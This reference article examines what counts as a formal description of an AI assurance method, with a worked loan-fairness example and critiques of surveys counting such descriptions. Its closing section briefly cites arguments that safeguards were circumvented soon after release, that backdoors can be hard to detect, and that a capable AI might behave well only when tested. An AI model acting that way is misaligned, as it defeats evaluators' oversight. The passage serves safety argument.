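# Formal descriptions of AI assurance methods: what counts as one, and why few papers give one

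## What an assurance method is and what "formal" can mean

AI assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that an AI system has a stated property, such as safety, fairness or transparency. An assurance method is a repeatable procedure that yields evidence for or against such a property. Some methods are tests, such as running a driving model through thousands of simulated junctions and counting the collisions. Others are proofs, for example that a controller can never issue a certain command. Others are reviews, in which outside reviewers look for flaws in a written argument that a system is fit for release.

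Assurance is older than AI. At first, engineers and regulators investigated each accident and wrote rules to prevent it from happening again. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes how the advanced engineering industries moved beyond this approach because such rules don't address new kinds of failure. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, but gives no explicit reason why meeting them should make the software trustworthy. Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021), in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, consider standard software methods inadequate for AI systems that learn, because errors can appear through changes that nobody programmed.

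Their survey also credits a paper for a "formal (quantitative and qualitative)" description of its method. Each of those adjectives has more than one meaning, so the number of papers that qualify depends on which meanings the reader picks.

### Verification, validation, testing and assurance

Verification is checking a system against its specification, the precise statement of what it must or must not do. Validation is checking that the system serves its real purpose. A loan classifier can pass verification but fail validation if it implements the bank's written lending policy exactly, but that policy turns away people who would have repaid.

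Published definitions do not all draw the line there. Batarseh and colleagues adopt definitions in which verification compares the product of a development phase with the conditions set at the start of that phase, and validation compares the system with its specified requirements. Both check against something written down, so both can miss a bad requirement. The paper also cites the US Department of Defense's 1995 definitions for simulation models, which are closer to the everyday contrast. In those, verification compares the model with its developer's description, and validation checks how accurately the model represents its subject.

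The survey uses a software testing board's definition of testing, which covers the planning, preparation and evaluation of software as well as running it, and so includes both verification and validation. Much machine-learning writing uses the word more narrowly, to mean running a trained model on data held back from training.

The survey proposes defining assurance very broadly, as a process, applied throughout the engineering lifecycle, that ensures a system's outcomes are valid, verified, trustworthy, "explainable to a layman", ethical, unbiased and fair, among other things. Common Criteria, an international standard under which laboratories evaluate the security of IT products, defines assurance as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its security requirements. This narrower definition is more useful for judging methods because people can compare how strong the grounds are. "Ensuring"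 leaves no room for degrees, and Rushby holds that assurance can never be an absolute guarantee.

### The system, the property and the method

A bank that announces "our loan model passed a fairness audit" has named the system but not the property the auditors tested for or the method they used, and a reader needs all three. The introduction to the 2017 edition of Common Criteria warns that an evaluation has meaning only in relation to the properties evaluated and the methods used, and that unsuitable methods or irrelevant properties can make the result meaningless. The next edition, from 2022, keeps the passage almost unchanged.

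Even the system needs defining, since it may be the classifier alone or the classifier together with the loan officer who can overrule it. Batarseh and colleagues place the evaluation of outcomes at the level of the whole system, where someone or something makes the decision. An auditor who tests only the classifier therefore has evidence about one component of that system.

Any of the three can be formal without the others. Graydon pointed out in *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) that source code is already a formal specification of software, and that proving code matches some other specification is far from proving that an aircraft is safe to fly. A neural network is formal in the same way, because it is a mathematical function completely determined by its weights. So a paper can contain pages of equations about a model and only one vague sentence on how anyone checked it. Whether such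 a paper "has a formal description" depends on what is being described.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has a stated property. A safety case is an assurance case in which that property is safety. Rushby breaks the argument into steps, each of which supports a local claim with evidence, lower-level claims, or both.

For the loan classifier, the top claim might be that the model treats men and women alike. One step supports this claim with measured approval rates and the subclaim that the applicants in the test resemble the bank's real applicants. Another step supports the subclaim with evidence from a record of how the team drew the sample and a comparison of the sample with last year's applications. A reviewer can accept the approval rates and still reject the case because they doubt the subclaim.

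Safety cases remain in use after approval. In Graydon's example, UK military contractors must maintain the safety case for as long as the contract runs. Its readers include certifiers, managers considering a change in operations, and engineers modifying the system, and many of them do not read formal logic.

Steps in such an argument can be deductive or inductive. In a deductive step, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. In an inductive step, they make the conclusion likely, but new evidence can still overturn it. Rushby expects any real assurance case to have at least one inductive step, because the circumstances a system may meet are potentially infinite and the resources for examining them are limited.

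### Graydon's three senses of "formal"

When people call an assurance argument formal, they may mean that its notation has a specified syntax, that symbols have replaced natural language, or that its reasoning is deductive. Graydon treats these as distinct issues, and short examples show that an argument can easily have one of these properties without another.

An assurance method can be formal in its syntax. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a widely used way of drawing assurance cases as diagrams, has rules about which elements may connect. For example, a goal (a claim) can directly support another goal, but a solution (a pointer to evidence) cannot appear in the context of an "away goal" (a reference to a claim defined elsewhere). The rules barely constrain the text inside the boxes, which is ordinary English. An engineer could follow every rule and still support the goal "the loan model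 is fair" with the solution "minutes of the meeting at which the team agreed that it was fair", even though the team's agreement does not show that the model is fair.

For symbols, Graydon uses an aircraft's thrust reversers, which must stay inhibited while the aircraft is off the ground. In symbolic form the requirement reads:

¬on_ground ⇒ ¬reversers_enabled

A computer can process this formula more easily than the English sentence. But someone first has to define on_ground in words, and the formula does not specify whether it means weight on one wheel or on all of them. Using symbols also doesn't make reasoning deductive. An engineer who writes that ok(x₁), ok(x₂) and so on up to ok(x₁₀₀₀) all hold, and concludes that ok(x) holds for every x, is reasoning inductively, even though the whole argument is in symbols.

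Deduction doesn't need symbols. The argument "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal" is in plain English, and if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true.

Safety arguments are seldom deductive. In a typical one, by Graydon's account, the team argues that it looked for hazards adequately and manages every hazard it found acceptably, and concludes that it manages all hazards acceptably. An accident caused by a hazard nobody had thought of would refute the conclusion. The team could make the argument deductive by changing the first premise to "we have identified all hazards". The inference would then be valid, but the reader would have as much reason to worry as before, because the new premise might be false. Since an author can make an argument deductive this easily, deductive form alone is poor evidence of its quality.

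### The grades in the Common Criteria

Security evaluators have their own three-grade scale for formality. The 2017 edition of Common Criteria defines informal as "expressed in natural language" and semiformal as "expressed in a restricted syntax language with defined semantics". The definition of formal adds that the semantics are "based on well-established mathematical concepts".

This scale considers semantics, which Graydon's list does not. Semantics are the rules that fix what an expression means, as opposed to the rules about which expressions the language permits. Rushby thinks GSN and its main rival, Claims-Argument-Evidence, both leave parts of their semantics undefined or up to the particular software tool. For example, a reader may take an assumption as one more premise, or as a condition without which the claim makes no sense, much as "x/y is greater than 3" makes no sense if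 y is zero. If Rushby is right, a GSN diagram falls short even of the semiformal grade, although engineers often describe the notation as semi-formal. The Socrates syllogism is also informal when written in English, even though its logic is sound.

That last result makes sense because the grades concern only how something is expressed. The standard uses separate terms for the strength of an analysis. To "trace" is to compare two things informally, with minimal rigour. To "demonstrate" is to reach a conclusion by an analysis less rigorous than a proof. "Justification" is stricter than demonstration, and to "prove" is to show a correspondence by formal analysis in the mathematical sense.

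The standard does not always use "formal" as its glossary defines it. It describes a "security problem" as a statement that defines the scope of the required security "in a formal manner", but the statement consists of threats, policies and assumptions, which vendors ordinarily write in prose. "Formal" there seems to mean something like "official".

The 2022 edition omits the three definitions from the glossary of Part 1. The term list in Part 3 has no entries for them either, judging by the Japanese translation from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). The grades still appear in the names of the requirements. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2023), the European adoption of the same Part 3, includes a "semiformal modular design" and, at the top of that family, a complete semiformal design "with formal high-level design presentation".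 One product can therefore come with design documents of two different grades. Because the grade describes a document, it makes little sense to call the product itself formal or informal.

### Three contrasts that go by "quantitative versus qualitative"

The survey's bracket, "quantitative and qualitative", brings in a second confusion, because researchers use that pair of words for at least three different contrasts.

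In everyday use, a methods section full of formulas counts as quantitative, and one full of prose counts as qualitative. These labels fit badly because the distinction is about notation. The thrust-reverser formula, for example, is symbolic but contains no quantities.

Program verification, the branch of computer science that checks programs against specifications, distinguishes between two kinds of properties. "The car never enters an occupied crossing" is either true or false of a given model of the car and its surroundings. "The probability that the car enters an occupied crossing during a trip is at most one in a million" is a claim about a number. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) works with both kinds in simulated vehicles, using shields, which are components that override an agent's unsafe actions. A deterministic shield permits only actions from which the agent can still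 stay safe whatever its surroundings do next. A probabilistic shield uses a model that assigns a probability to each outcome, and it blocks actions that carry too much risk. The two cases differ only in the form of the answer, and the mathematics is equally exact in both.

In assurance cases, the contrast concerns confidence, or how strongly the evidence and argument justify belief in a claim. One reviewer may write "we judge this claim well supported" and another may assign it a probability of 0.95. Neither practice is well justified. Rushby finds no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess inductive arguments, though he is more hopeful than many about probabilistic ones. Graydon notes that researchers have proposed many ways to rate how likely a claim is to be true, but that none is known to be adequate in all cases.

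The last two contrasts are easy to confuse because both can produce a probability. "One collision per million trips" describes the car, while "we are 95 per cent confident of that" describes the argument. A team can hold a yes-or-no claim with numerical confidence, or base a numerical claim on a panel's judgement, so readers who see a percentage in a safety document should find out whether it describes the system or the argument.

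A qualitative description can therefore be fully formal. For example, the claim that no reachable state of a program violates a given condition has an exact meaning, though it contains no measurement. The claim "our model is 97 per cent fair" is informal despite its number, because there is no rule for obtaining the 97. The useful distinction is between a qualitative formal description, whose result is a verdict or a structure, and a quantitative formal description, whose result is a number that comes with a rule for obtaining it.

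### One fairness check, described four ways

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to approve or refuse loans, and a team wants to check it for discrimination by sex. Sex is the protected attribute here, a characteristic on which law or policy forbids discrimination. The team could describe its check in at least four ways. A practical way to judge each description is to ask what a second team could repeat from it alone.

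In loose prose, the report might read, "We examined the model's decisions carefully and are satisfied that it treats men and women fairly." From this, a second team would learn the topic of the check, but not which decisions to examine, what counted as unfair, or how much unfairness the first team would have accepted. If the second team reached the opposite conclusion, nobody could tell whether the two teams disagreed about the model or about the meaning of "fairly".

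A structured checklist is a clear improvement. It might have four items, each with a yes-or-no box and a space for evidence:

- Does the model receive the applicant's sex as an input?
- Is the training data representative of the bank's applicants?
- Has the team compared approval rates for men and women?
- Has someone outside the team reviewed the comparison?

A second team can go through the same items in the same order and see where its answers differ. The teams should agree on the first item, but they may well disagree on the second because the checklist doesn't define "representative". Both teams can truthfully tick "yes" on the third even after finding a large gap. The checklist is formal in Graydon's syntactic sense but not in his other two senses. It lets people repeat the steps of the check but doesn't ensure that they will reach the same verdict.

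The next version is a rule: changing only the protected attribute never changes the decision. Write f for the classifier, x for everything in an application except sex, and a and b for any two recorded values of sex. The rule is then

f(x, a) = f(x, b) for every x, a and b.

The result is a verdict, so this is a qualitative formal description. How a second team checks it depends on what access the team has. Suppose the classifier computes a score s(x) from the other facts, adds a bonus v if the applicant is a man, and approves when the total reaches a threshold t. If v is zero, the rule holds. If v is positive, the rule fails exactly for applicants whose score is at least t − v but below t, so the team only needs to check whether any possible application has a score in that range. It can do this from the formula, without data on real customers.

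A team that can only submit applications and read the decisions is in a weaker position, but it can submit each application twice, with the sex switched the second time. One changed decision refutes the rule, and any other team can reproduce that counterexample. Ten thousand pairs with unchanged decisions do not prove the rule unless they cover every possible application. The rule states only the property, so a full description of the method must also include which of these procedures the team followed.

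The last version sets a numerical limit and a sampling rule. The approval rates of men and women may differ by at most 0.05. To measure the difference, a team draws 2,000 applications from men and 2,000 from women at random from those the bank received last year, runs the classifier on all of them, and reports the difference in approval rates with a 95 per cent confidence interval. A second team can repeat this procedure. It will not get the same figure, because it will draw different applications, but it can use the sampling rule to calculate how far apart the two figures are likely to be.

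The wording still leaves a gap of its own, as a worked case shows. Say the classifier approves 62 per cent of the sampled men and 59 per cent of the women. The measured gap is 0.03, which is under the limit. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 2000 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 2000) ≈ 0.015,

so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0 to about 0.06. If the limit applies to the measured gap, the classifier passes. If the whole interval has to lie within the limit, it fails. With 10,000 applications from each group and the same approval rates, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.016 to 0.044 and the classifier would pass on either reading. Two honest teams could thus take the same data and the same 0.05 and announce opposite verdicts, unless the description includes the decision rule as well.

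The two formal versions also test different properties. A classifier that is not given the applicant's sex satisfies the switching rule automatically, but it can still show a wide gap in approval rates if it relies on income or job history and these differ between men and women in the bank's data. A classifier can also break the switching rule while approving men and women at practically equal rates. This would happen if it approved men with even application numbers and women with odd ones, since switching the recorded sex would reverse every decision.

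Notation matters less than one might expect. The English sentence "changing only the protected attribute never changes the decision" is informal by the Common Criteria's definition, while the line of symbols above is formal if its terms have a fixed mathematical meaning. But a second team could run the same check from either, as long as someone has specified what counts as a decision, which values the attribute can take and which applications are possible.

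## How few papers give a formal description: the 2021 survey and later counts

The claim that work on fair, safe, transparent and trustworthy AI lacks formal methods comes from one sentence in the 2021 survey by Batarseh and colleagues. The survey's appendix scores 244 works, and by those scores almost three quarters describe their method formally. The scores are too erratic to confirm or refute the claim. Later reviewers asked narrower questions, such as whether a paper tests its explanations on more than hand-picked examples, and most of them found large gaps.

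### How the survey found and scored its papers

Batarseh and colleagues searched for work from 1985 to 2021, using the terms "assurance", "validation", "verification" and "testing" across nine subareas of AI, from expert systems (programs that reason with rules taken from human specialists) to deep learning. To broaden the search, they added data bias, data incompleteness, Fair AI, Explainable AI and Ethical AI. They accepted conference papers, journal articles, books, dissertations and industry white papers. They don't report how many works the search returned or how they chose among them.

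That list of search terms doesn't include Safe AI, Transparent AI or Trustworthy AI, so if the survey found few papers on those topics, the choice of terms could be the reason. Of the 244 works, 107 are from 2019 or 2020 and only one is from 2021, so the survey predates nearly all work on today's chatbots.

Each work gets one point or none on ten metrics:

1. The method is specific to AI systems.
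2. The work gives a "formal (quantitative and qualitative)" description of its method.
3. The authors report successful results.
4. A big dataset for testing comes with the method.
5. The method could handle big real-world systems.
6. The authors declare that they achieved an assured AI system.
7. The method has no obvious limitations.
8. The method generalises to other AI systems.
9. The authors applied it to a real-world problem.
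10. The authors compared it with other methods.

The total is a score out of ten, and only two works score ten. Batarseh and colleagues meant it to help readers sort through a large literature, and they chose the metrics by what makes "a useful reference paper". They did not design metric 2 to estimate how common formal descriptions are. Some metrics are also rough. Metrics 3 and 6 overlap heavily, and metric 7 is headed "Mentioned limitations" although the point goes to methods without any.

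Metric 2 has a similar mismatch. Its heading is "The existence of a formal method", but its text is about whether the work formally describes its method. A team could use an automatic proof tool and describe its work vaguely. Another team could run a questionnaire study, which involves no formal methods, and specify the sampling and statistics exactly. The survey doesn't define "formal" in a way that would let a scorer decide how to score either one.

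It is also unclear whether "and" means that a paper needs both kinds of description. If so, a paper that proves a yes-or-no property but measures nothing would get 0, and so would a paper that reports only an error rate with a confidence interval. But "and" could also be read as in "we sell new and used books", in which case either kind would be enough.

The scores fit the loose reading better. Gulshan and colleagues' 2016 study of how accurately an algorithm detects diabetic eye disease received the point, as did Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh's *Verifying expert systems* (1992), whose subtitle includes "a logical framework". But de Laat's philosophical article on whether transparency can restore accountability also received it, and that article is hard to count as formal on any reading.

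### The sentence behind the scarcity claim

On AI that is fair, safe, transparent or trustworthy, Batarseh and colleagues write that "few papers without substantial formal methods were found", whereas explainable AI "has been central". Taken literally, this means that nearly all papers in those four areas have substantial formal methods, but the contrast with explainable AI makes that meaning unlikely. They may have meant that they found few papers on these topics, and that those few lacked formal methods. Or "without" may be a slip for "with", in which case there could be plenty of papers but hardly any formal ones. Nothing else in the survey shows which they meant, and a shortage of papers would call for a different remedy from a shortage of rigour.

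The works they cite help little. For Safe AI, they cite Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which reviews other people's methods. For Transparent AI, they cite Abdollahi and Nasraoui's 2018 chapter on explainable recommender systems, and for Trustworthy AI, a 2016 work by Aitken on machine self-confidence. They cite nothing for Fair AI.

In the appendix, Everitt and Abdollahi score 0 for formal description, as the sentence implies. Aitken has two entries for 2016, both scoring 1, though the reference list has only one. Hagras (2018), the survey's example for the supposedly well-served area of explainable AI, scores 0.

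### A recount of the appendix

The appendix gives the metric 2 scores in a column headed M, without a total. The column adds up to 178 points across 244 entries, or 73 per cent. (This tally and those of the appendix below are this reference's own.) The share was highest before 2000, at 33 of 37 entries, followed by 23 of 33 for 2000 to 2009, 75 of 111 for 2010 to 2019, and 47 of 63 for 2020 and 2021. The survey's data therefore show no general scarcity and no steady decline.

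The scarcity claim concerns four areas, though, and the appendix labels entries by technique instead, such as "deep learning" or "knowledge-based systems". A crude substitute for the missing labels is to search the titles for the word stems "fair", "safe", "transparen" and "trust".

| Stem in the title | Entries | Entries with the point |
|---|---|---|
| fair | 6 | 3 |
| safe | 9 | 6 |
| transparen | 5 | 3 |
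| trust | 35 | 20 |
| any of the four | 49 | 28 (57%) |
| none of the four | 195 | 150 (77%) |

The rows for single stems add up to more than 49 because some titles contain several.

This gives the scarcity claim some support, since works with these words in their titles have the point less often than the rest, though more than half still have it. The middle column is more striking, with only six titles on fairness, nine on safety and five on transparency. Those counts are very low for a survey of this size, which fits the idea that the authors found few papers of any kind. The 35 titles with "trust" don't fit that idea.

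Entries labelled "explainable AI" have the point no more often than entries in the survey as a whole, at 46 of 66, or 70 per cent. The differences between techniques are larger. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, 24 of 26 entries have the point, compared with 17 of 31 under the general label "machine learning".

Selecting papers by title words is imprecise. It misses Agarwal and colleagues' paper on generating tests for individual discrimination, which is about fairness and has the point, but includes two papers by Uslu and colleagues on trust-based decisions about food, energy and water. Neither Aitken entry is among the 49.

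A zero can also mean that a work had no method to describe. This is true of at least 23 of the 66 entries with 0, or about a third. Seventeen have "survey" or "review" in the title. The other six are two reviews whose titles lack both words, a report on a 1999 conference, Wing's position paper *Trustworthy AI*, the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the European Commission's 2020 white paper.

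The reviews among these works do not explain why the trust and fairness group scores lower. Twenty entries in the appendix have "survey" or "review" in the title, and three of them received the point. Without those twenty, the trust and fairness group has 28 points in 44 entries (64 per cent), and the rest have 147 in 180 (82 per cent). The gap is nearly as wide as before. It still depends on few judgements, since ten different scores among the group's original 49 entries would have closed it.

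### How far the scores can be trusted

It is quite possible that ten scores are wrong. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska's *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) computes the range of outputs a network can produce, with a mathematical guarantee. It is about as formal as work on neural networks gets, but it scored 0 for formal description. Jha and colleagues' paper on a "confidence metric" for neural networks also scored 0. The *Algorithmic Accountability Policy Toolkit* (2018) from the AI Now Institute, a research body on the social effects of AI, scored 1.

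A definition of "formal" that covers any orderly prose account of steps could justify the toolkit's score, but it should also cover Raji and colleagues' 2020 framework for auditing algorithms inside a company, which sets out an audit from end to end. That framework has a 0, although its scores on the other nine metrics are identical to the toolkit's. No single definition of "formal" seems able to produce all four results.

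Other points went to works that are hardly about AI assurance. The search terms matched a 1997 paper by Jones and colleagues that validates a genetic algorithm for fitting molecules together, and a 1995 review by Singer and colleagues of how assurances of confidentiality affect people's answers in opinion research. Both have the point for a formal description. So does a paper by Pèpe and colleagues on predicting crystal structures, which Batarseh and colleagues describe as work on surgery videos. Forster's 2006 thesis on machine consciousness, subtitled "An African Theological contribution", has the points for a formal description, a big dataset and a big AI system.

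Of the 178 entries with the point, 129 also have the point for reporting successful results, compared with only six of the 66 without it. This pattern suggests that the scorers may have given the first point to papers that develop a technique and show it working, and withheld it from papers that discuss a topic. Papers that develop techniques do tend to contain more formulas, but the connection is loose.

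Batarseh and colleagues publish no coding guide, which would have told a second person how to score the same papers. They also report no measure of agreement between scorers, and they don't identify who did the scoring. Agreement matters here because high raw agreement is cheap when most papers get the point. Two people who each gave it at random to 73 per cent of the papers would still agree on about 61 papers in every hundred. Reviewers therefore usually report a statistic such as Cohen's kappa,

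κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the scorers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Without any such figure, the 73 per cent has an error of unknown size, and it would be a mistake to replace "formal descriptions are scarce" with "formal descriptions are common" on the strength of it.

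### Explanation methods and hand-picked examples

Explainable AI has a larger and better documented count. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers 606 papers published at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 312 introduced a method for explaining a model. One in three of those 312 evaluated the method with anecdotal evidence alone, and one in five ran a study with users.

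Anecdotal evidence here means a few convincing-looking examples, which the researchers may have cherry-picked. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog", and the explanation is a heatmap that highlights the dog's outline. A person looking at the heatmap cannot tell whether it reveals anything about the model, even if it looks sensible. Nauta and colleagues cite a finding by Adebayo and others that such heatmaps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines in any picture and has no connection with the classifier.

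Nauta and colleagues counted how researchers test their explanation methods, which is separate from how they describe them. A paper can define its method in exact mathematics and then evaluate it by showing six pictures. Such a paper would probably earn the point for a formal description on the 2021 survey's metric, but Nauta and colleagues would count it among the papers with only anecdotal evidence.

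A user study does not automatically make an evaluation rigorous either. Users can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but a plausible explanation may misdescribe the model, and a faithful one will look wrong if the model has learned a nonsensical rule from flawed data. Tests without users avoid this problem, for instance by altering the inputs that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the prediction changes. But such tests are stand-ins for human understanding, and some researchers accept them only after user studies have shown that people can interpret that type of model.

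The review excludes fairness and safety, so the "one in three" figure applies to explanation methods, not to AI assurance in general.

### Trustworthiness papers without verification or validation

In a smaller review, *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the full texts of the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of AIES and FAccT, two conferences on the ethics and fairness of AI, for the word "trustworthiness". They screened 235 articles and kept 43, after excluding surveys and articles that call for trustworthy AI but never define, measure or model it.

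Of those 43 articles, 34 gave no explicit account of verification or validation. The reviewers took both terms from a quality-management standard, in which validation differs from verification mainly in that it must take place under real conditions of use.

Some of the 34 may have had nothing to verify, since about a third of the 43 articles are normative: they argue about what trustworthiness ought to be. Even if all of these were among the 34, roughly 20 of the 29 or so empirical articles would still lack any explicit verification or validation. The shortage is therefore real within this set, but the set is small and odd. It would exclude, for example, a paper that tests a classifier for discrimination without using the word "trustworthiness".

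Some of the other nine articles don't check systems either. Five used questionnaires. One of these describes an experiment with 300 participants on how people's trust develops, erodes and recovers while an AI system helps them make decisions. The study is careful, but it measures the participants' state of mind. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and people can trust a system that lacks it. Mehrotra and colleagues complain that the field conflates trust with trustworthiness.

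Many of the 43 articles contain measurements, including ratings on scales, error rates, and how often people follow the system's advice. The shortage is mostly of checks on whether these measurements capture what the researchers think they do. The scoring is better documented than in the 2021 survey. Three researchers independently coded a quarter of the papers, with an average kappa of 0.62, and reached 0.91 after two months of discussion and recoding. This shows that they came to agree with one another, but not whether an outsider would code the papers the same way.

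### Many measures of fairness, few of accountability

The 2021 sentence groups fairness, safety, transparency and trustworthiness. McCormack and Bendechache (2024) give reason to separate them in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. They started with 971 papers from Google Scholar and ended with 63 publications, including some official standards and EU documents. They sorted the evaluation criteria in these publications by the seven principles that the European Commission's expert group set out in 2019: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

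Fairness had by far the most formal descriptions. Existing measures compare outcomes between groups, compare individuals, or consider several protected attributes together. Some are tailored to a single use. For loan approval, one team scored how far a model widened access to credit and weighed this against its negative effect on minority borrowers. Another team proposed an index and stated what level they considered acceptable.

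Safety also had a fair number of measures, several of which count how often simulated attacks succeed. For transparency, the reviewers found mostly questionnaires and checklists, plus two simple ratios for data, one of which is the share of precise data in a dataset. They found little that was quantifiable for human oversight or accountability, and they knew of no established metrics for societal and environmental well-being.

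These results can't be turned into a percentage of papers, because McCormack and Bendechache included only publications that propose or discuss ways of evaluating one of the principles. Their search string also favoured some principles over others, since it contained "bias", "fairness" and "transparency" but not "safety", "robustness", "privacy" or "accountability". That may be why they call the evaluation of privacy little researched, even though they describe differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding controlled randomness, as widely researched and deployed.

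Even with these flaws, the review is good evidence that quantitative descriptions of fair AI exist. By 2024 there were many competing formulas and no standard for choosing among them. The reviewers also point out that most of the formulas compare outcomes for groups or individuals and leave out other parts of fairness, such as whether disabled people can use the system or whether the people it affects had any say in its design.

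### Benchmarks with scores but no stated error

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined whether benchmark scores support the claims people draw from them. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out most of those. On a sample of 50 papers, the model's choices matched human ones fairly well, with an F1 score of 84 per cent (F1 combines the share of relevant papers it caught with the share of its picks that were relevant). Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445 benchmarks.

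Most of the benchmarks (78.2 per cent) came with a definition of what they measure. The reviewers judged 52.2 per cent of these definitions to be widely agreed and 47.8 per cent to be contested, so about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people intend and made up 8.1 per cent of the total, often had contested definitions, such as that of "harmlessness".

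Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of all the figures in these reviews, this is the closest to a count of quantitative formal descriptions that also state their error. If one model scores 81 and another 79 on one of the other 84 per cent of benchmarks, a reader cannot tell whether the difference would hold on a new set of questions.

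Adding error bars afterwards would not always fix this. In the loan example, the confidence interval had a clear meaning because the team drew applications at random from a known pool. Only 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their tasks. 12.3 per cent relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0 per cent did so in part. One can compute an interval for such a benchmark, but it is hard to say which larger set of tasks it describes.

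Bean and colleagues had two reviewers read 46 of the papers. The reviewers' agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a variant of Cohen's kappa that assumes chance spreads answers evenly over the options. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing on about 76 papers in every hundred. The 0.524 is an average over 30 questions, some of which surely left more room for disagreement than others. Whether a definition is "contested" is a judgement, while whether a paper reports a statistical test is fairly easy to check, so the 47.8 per cent for contested definitions deserves more caution than the 16.0 per cent for statistical tests.

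Two benchmarks with the same label may measure different things, even if each has a written definition and a scoring rule. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped benchmarks that claim to measure similar concepts, such as bias or refusal, and compared how each benchmark ranks the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model near the top of one should usually be near the top of the other. For safety concepts, the rankings within a group were often weakly correlated.

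A weak correlation doesn't prove that either benchmark is bad. The developers may have had different but equally reasonable ideas of the concept, and the researchers assigned the shared labels themselves. For example, they classified both a benchmark for "safety discrimination capabilities" and one described as a "content safety dataset" as safety detection.

One of their cases, BBQ, is harder to explain away. It is a set of questions about social groups that developers use to test models for bias. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks, so the score may largely reflect how well a model reasons. Desai and colleagues say it is often the only bias result companies report when they release a new model.

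## The view that a formal description needs a specification and a proof

Formal methods is the branch of computer science that specifies systems mathematically and proves or checks properties of them. In this field, a formal description of an assurance method needs a mathematical model of the system, a specification, and a derivation that somebody else can check. Of the four loan checks, only the rule about switching the applicant's sex could meet this standard, and only if the team derived it from the classifier's formula. Even a carefully drawn sample would not make the measured gap in approval rates formal in this sense.

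Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual procedure. A verifier takes a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E) and the property to check (Φ), and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, the verifier usually gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. If the answer is yes, some tools also give a proof. For the loan classifier, S is the scoring formula, E is the set of possible applications, and Φ is the switching rule.

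Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the same task as E, M ⊨ P, which means that model M satisfies property P in environment E. For a machine-learned model, she changes this to D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for the data, including data the model will receive only after release.

Traditional proofs cover all inputs, but a recruiting tool only needs to be fair on future applicant populations similar to the one it learned from. A proof of its fairness therefore needs an exact definition of "similar". Developers may base that definition on the same assumptions they used to build the model, in which case any mistakes in those assumptions carry over to the proof. Wing suggests, among other things, checking the description of the data separately with statistical tools. If that check is needed, even the view that requires a specification and a proof relies on some measurement.

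### Why ask for a proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system, because testers can't show that they have found every failure. By their account, users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Someone could also plant a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect. And a capable system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

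They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, since engineers calculate loads and add a safety margin without proving that a bridge will stand.

A better argument is that a proof is much easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so a regulator could trust that program without understanding the proof or the AI system. If the proof passes, the only remaining dispute is whether the model and the specification fit reality. Graydon's warning still applies, because anyone can make an argument deductive by assuming enough. But here the assumptions are at least written down, so a critic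 can challenge each one.

Researchers who hold this view do not always apply their definition strictly. Seshia and colleagues use "formal verification" for any technique that uses some aspect of formal methods, including simulations that search for violations of a formal specification and may miss some. In this usage, a technique must have a specification, but a proof is closer to an ideal than a requirement.

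### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want the strict standard for whole AI systems acting in the world. A "guaranteed safe" system comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
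- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model

The world model is the unusual part. Without one, a verifier can only prove how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It could prove that a drug-design system never proposes a molecule on a list of known poisons, but it couldn't prove that the proposed molecules are harmless, because harm depends on what they do in a human body.

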